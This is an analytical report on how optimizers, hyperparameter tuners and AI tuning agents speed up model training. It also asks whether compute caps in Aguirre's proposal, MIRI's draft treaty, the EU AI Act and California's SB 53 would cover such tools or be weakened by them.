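The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that people had put about $250,000 worth of effort into improving NanoGPT training. That is about nine months' pay for one person at the median that Cottier and colleagues assumed, $330,000 a year. METR also estimated that agents running on individual models become more expensive than people once spending on the task passes a few thousand dollars. However, it tested older agents, and newer ones such as Claude Fable 5 have since done much better on the speedrun.

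### What is the tool replacing?

How much a tool saves depends on the settings it replaces. By the rough conversion from Bergsma and colleagues' losses, a search that always finds the best learning rate would give a speedup of about 2.4 if the old rate was one-eighth of the best value, and 1.07 if it was half. If all training in the invented budget had the same fault, correcting it would save 47 in the first case and 5 in the second. If an expert had already found the best rate, the search would save nothing and its own compute would add to the cost.

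The right baseline for estimating savings is whatever the team would have used without the tool. For a company experienced in training large models, that is probably a well-tuned recipe from its last model. A newcomer may instead copy hyperparameters from a paper about a different model. Published recipes and scaling laws narrow the gap between the two by letting newcomers reuse the results of searches that others have already run.

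Denain and Wu checked whether companies behind the leaders spend a larger share of their compute on final runs, since they can learn from the leaders what works and should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

### How much past progress came from better optimizers?

Budgets show what a speedup would be worth today. Another way to judge these tools is by how much of the past gain in training efficiency came from what they improve.

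Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

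The recipes include the architecture and starting weights as well as the optimizer, learning-rate schedule and other hyperparameters, so optimizers and tuning account for only part of the 3.7-fold gain. Spread evenly over six years, the full gain is about 24% a year. At that pace, switching to an optimizer with a compute speedup of 1.1 times equals about five months of progress in recipes, and a speedup of 1.4 times equals about a year and a half.

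These figures come from runs of at most $10^{19}$ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters. Imbue's 70-billion-parameter run used about 84,000 times as many operations. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones, so small tests can understate their benefit. For optimizers the evidence is mixed, since Muon's lead over AdamW shrank with model size but grew with the amount of data.

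Older research doesn't isolate optimizers either. An Epoch AI analysis of 231 language models, for example, counts better optimizers, architectures and other innovations together as "algorithmic progress".

### Why is pretraining loss falling faster?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on text from OpenAI's own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes loss as a common measure of progress that could support shared safety standards.

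*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of the data, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

More compute, better text and a better architecture also lower the loss, so a loss curve alone can't show whether a better optimizer caused the faster fall in loss. But a rough calculation suggests that one change of optimizer would explain very little of it. Suppose the loss falls by a fixed amount each time effective compute (actual compute multiplied by any gains in efficiency) doubles. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute would have to double seven times as often, for example 14 times a year instead of two. A speedup of 1.1 provides about a seventh of one doubling, and a speedup of 1.4 provides about half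 of one.

gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and began using far more compute. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, but considers it the default explanation that others have to beat. Better optimizers could be part of that research, though nothing public shows how large a part.

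Pretraining loss would also miss some of the benefits of tuning. Kaplan (2026), who publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. If population-based training or joint-fidelity search improved reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the loss curve would not change.

### What is speeding up progress at Anthropic?

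METR staff also worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing researchers and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, although it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

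METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of this acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR is estimating who or what did the extra work, not which changes made the models better. If Claude designed a better optimizer, the gain would count both as AI's contribution and as progress in optimizers, so the 80% doesn't limit how much came from optimizers or tuning. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

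Another explanation for the late-2025 acceleration is that it came mainly from a new stage of training, which tuning tools may have helped with but didn't create. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes this case by pointing out that OpenAI's progress on a combined index of benchmarks roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, which may have been the same change happening later at another company. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration.

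### Do savings lower spending?

A developer that trains more efficiently can spend less, or spend the same and get a better model. The largest companies have so far increased their spending. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, but the total compute for developing GPT-5 was probably higher. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

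Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A speedup of 1.1 saves 9%, which spending growth at that rate would offset in 25 days. Much of the money is also committed in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Finishing a run early doesn't recover money a company has already agreed to pay for chips, but it frees the chips for another experiment.

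If the company puts the whole gain into a larger model, a speedup of 1.1 is like having 10% more compute. Under the Chinchilla guideline of increasing model size and data together, that is enough to train a model with about 5% more parameters on about 5% more tokens.

Smaller companies that rent chips by the hour have more reason to keep the savings. MiniMax rents all of its R&D compute. A 1.1x speedup across the $142 million it spent on this compute in the first three quarters of 2025 would have saved at most $13 million, about a quarter of its revenue over the same period.

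## Would limits on general AI cover these tools?

Some proposals would restrict powerful general-purpose AI but leave narrow tools alone. These proposals usually include limits on training compute, a rough measure of how capable a model is. Tuning tools and optimizers complicate this approach because they are narrow but help developers train general models. If they mainly save engineers' time, exempting them does little to weaken a compute limit, but if they greatly reduce the compute needed to train large models, developers can use them to build more capable models within the same limit.

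### Aguirre's test

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the most dangerous AI systems are those that combine three properties:

- **Autonomy.** The system can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. It also qualifies if someone could easily make it do so. Trading bots and self-driving cars are strong in autonomy, but GPT-4 isn't.
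- **Generality.** The system handles a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 is strong in generality. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, isn't.
- **Intelligence.** The system matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 are strong in intelligence, but GPT-4 isn't.

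The requirements become stricter as a system gains more of these properties. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | nothing |
| One property | nothing | possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two properties | registration with a national authority | a safety case and independent audits |
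| All three | official approval of a safety plan | a safety case that guarantees limited risk, and a permanent off switch |

Developers of systems with all three properties would also be liable for any harm, even if they weren't at fault. Separately, Aguirre would prohibit any model that takes more than $10^{27}$ operations to train.

### A Bayesian tuner, VeLO and an agent

**Autonomy.** A Bayesian tuner such as Vizier can direct hundreds of trials overnight, but it only suggests values within ranges a person has set. That probably makes it weak in autonomy, although a trading bot also does little more than choose numbers. VeLO can control every weight update in a run of 200,000 steps, but it affects nothing outside the model it trains. A tuning agent is strong in autonomy because it edits code, runs commands and chooses what to try next, sometimes for days.

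Vizier has tuned both neural networks and cookie recipes, but each time its task was to propose the next setting based on earlier scores. VeLO can train many kinds of network, but it only produces weight updates. Both fit Aguirre's description of a narrow system, which has a fixed and limited range of tasks. An agent built on a leading language model is general, even if its user only asks it about learning rates.

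The intelligence test compares a narrow system with experts only at its own task, so Vizier may well qualify as strong. VeLO would qualify on small models, where it usually beat the best of 1,000 NAdamW trials, but not on large ones. Claude Fable 5 came close to the best human entry in the nanoGPT speedrun and is capable at many other tasks, so an agent built on it would count as strong.

Vizier and VeLO are therefore strong in at most one property, unless a regulator treats an automated tuner like a trading bot. The agent is strong in all three. Limiting it to a list of 14 settings probably wouldn't exempt it, because a system counts as passive only if modest changes wouldn't let it act on its own. Using a much weaker model might exempt it, since Aguirre gives a small language model as an example of the least problematic kind of AI. Centaur matched TPE with a model of only 0.8 billion parameters.

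AdamW and Muon are formulas rather than AI systems, so the test doesn't apply to them, or to any better formula that an agent discovers. Aguirre's limits on compute would have to account for their effect.

### How efficiency weakens a cap

Suppose the law caps training at $C$ operations and a new method has a compute speedup of $e$. A developer can then stay within the cap and train a model that would otherwise have taken

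$$C_{\text{effective}} = e \times C$$

If a tool speeds up training by a factor of $e$, the regulator would have to lower a cap of $C$ operations to $C/e$ to cancel the gain. Under Aguirre's cap of $10^{27}$ operations, a speedup of 1.1 would let a developer do the equivalent of $1.1 \times 10^{27}$ operations of training, and the regulator could offset this by cutting the cap by 9%. A speedup of 2 would require a cut of 50%.

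Existing laws use compute to decide which models must meet extra requirements, and don't ban models above a certain size. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than $10^{23}$ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Above $10^{25}$, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of general models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train.

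The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed much stricter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have inspectors approve and monitor training runs above $10^{22}$ operations and would ban runs above $10^{24}$.

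The table shows how many successive speedups it would take to close the gaps between these thresholds.

| Thresholds | Gap | Speedups of 1.1 | Speedups of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU systemic risk to SB 53 | 10 times | 25 | 4 |
| EU general-purpose to EU systemic risk | 100 times | 49 | 7 |
| MIRI monitoring to MIRI ban | 100 times | 49 | 7 |

A single speedup of 1.1 is also small compared with regulators' own uncertainty. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, reports that the Commission first proposed a threshold of $10^{22}$ operations for general-purpose models. The Commission raised this tenfold after deciding that some of the smaller models it had used as examples were academic or nonprofit research projects that the law shouldn't cover. It also accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%, which is larger than the effect of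 a 1.1 speedup.

A change that speeds up the arithmetic without reducing the number of operations, as AlphaEvolve's probably did for Gemini, doesn't weaken a cap. The developer finishes sooner but can't train a more capable model under the cap.

Small gains do add up, however, and seven speedups of 1.1 times combine to nearly double training speed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a speedup of 1.1 times equals about a month of progress, and a hundredfold gain takes a little over four years. Better optimizers and tuning account for only part of that decline. In Patel and Han's small-scale tests, all improvements to training recipes combined came to about 24% a year. At that pace, a hundredfold gain would take about 21 years.

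### Do search trials count towards the limit?

Under a strict cap, a developer with spare compute can't use it for a larger final run, so it may accept a search that uses far more compute than it saves. If trials don't count towards the cap, the developer can legally spend extra money on them to get a better model.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, whether the limits cover these tools depends on the threshold. For the $10^{23}$ threshold, developers count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's own parameters, so trials on other models don't count. For the $10^{25}$ threshold, they generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines exempt compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training.

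That exception seems to cover a search whose results engineers read and apply. It is less clear whether the exception covers an automated search, which can pass the best settings straight to the final run without anyone learning anything. The guidelines don't mention hyperparameter search. But a developer who generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100, and a regulator could likewise count the compute used for discarded trials. Developers don't have to count the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers, and a learned optimizer might qualify as one.

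Whether search compute counts would hardly matter for most searches on proxy models. The muTransfer search for the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 used only 7% as much compute as the final run, well within the 30% margin. It would matter a great deal for population-based training. Imbue's 70-billion-parameter run was far below the threshold for systemic risk, but training 20 full-size copies would exceed it, at about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The compute used to train the surviving weights, about one run's worth, clearly counts. The guidelines, which aren't binding, don't settle whether the rest does.

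SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It doesn't mention tuning trials, and the most natural reading is that separate trials don't count. California's Department of Technology must review the definition by January 2027 and every year after, and could recommend clearer wording.

Aguirre would count every computation that could have affected a model's output, going back to the last point where a person made a significant change. Trials that people discard using their own judgment wouldn't count. Oddly, this means that if an engineer picks the best of 100 trials, the other 99 don't count, but they probably do if Vizier picks it automatically.

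MIRI's draft is the only one of these texts that mentions hyperparameter search. Its definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", but it doesn't make clear whether inspectors should add up the trials. Training one of the Step Law study's billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, for example, takes about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, too few to need approval. But the whole study used nearly a million GPU-hours. On H100 chips running at 40% of capacity, that would be about $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, enough to make the study illegal if it counted as a single run.

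### Restricting research on training methods

MIRI's draft would also restrict research on the methods themselves, including improvements that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed to develop highly capable general-purpose AI. An international body would decide which research to monitor and which to ban, and participating countries couldn't fund, teach or publish the banned research.

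A speedup of 1.1 is hardly dramatic, so an optimizer like Muon might fall outside that wording. But in their notes on the draft, Scher and colleagues say the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. Training runs above $10^{22}$ operations would also be limited to approved techniques, and the draft lists optimizers among the methods used to create frontier models. AdamW would presumably be approved, but a new optimizer would have to wait for approval. OPAL would be particularly hard to approve because its agent rewrites the optimizer during training, whereas inspectors would review the code beforehand and allow only small changes agreed in advance.

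Even a narrow learned optimizer could exceed the compute limit. Meta-training VeLO took roughly $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations if we count the chips' full capacity. Counting only the arithmetic they performed would probably put it below the limit but still well above the monitoring threshold. The international body could grant an exception if it considered the project safe.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that it is necessary here because limiting only compute would still let AI improve through better algorithms. If compute requirements kept falling threefold a year, a model that now takes $10^{24}$ operations to train would take only $10^{22}$ after about four years. Training it on 16 H100 chips, the most that anyone could own without monitoring, would then take about a week instead of two years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher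 and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. MIRI was still promoting the agreement in May 2026 (*Summary*, 2026).

The main argument against such restrictions is that these tools are ordinary and widely useful. The same optimizer can train a chatbot or a network that reads medical scans, and researchers have tested VeLO on reconstructing MRI images and predicting the properties of molecules. To protect this kind of work, MIRI's draft permits research on specific applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery and industrial automation. A hospital could therefore keep using existing optimizers. But someone developing a better optimizer for medical images would have trouble claiming the exemption if the new optimizer also made language models cheaper to train.

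A ban would also be hard to enforce, because research on optimizers needs little hardware. Fable's speedrun search used eight GPUs and roughly $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, so MIRI's draft would not have required monitoring of either the chips or the training. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors placed inside companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, but that millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that telling harmless AI work from dangerous work is a particular challenge.

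The alternative is to leave research alone and lower the caps as methods improve, which Aguirre's plan allows. This would offset small, steady gains from any source, including better data. But every cut would bring more small companies and ordinary computers under the rules, and a sudden jump in efficiency could come before regulators could respond. Aguirre cites a study that found the compute needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, he writes, a compute limit wouldn't stay useful for very long.
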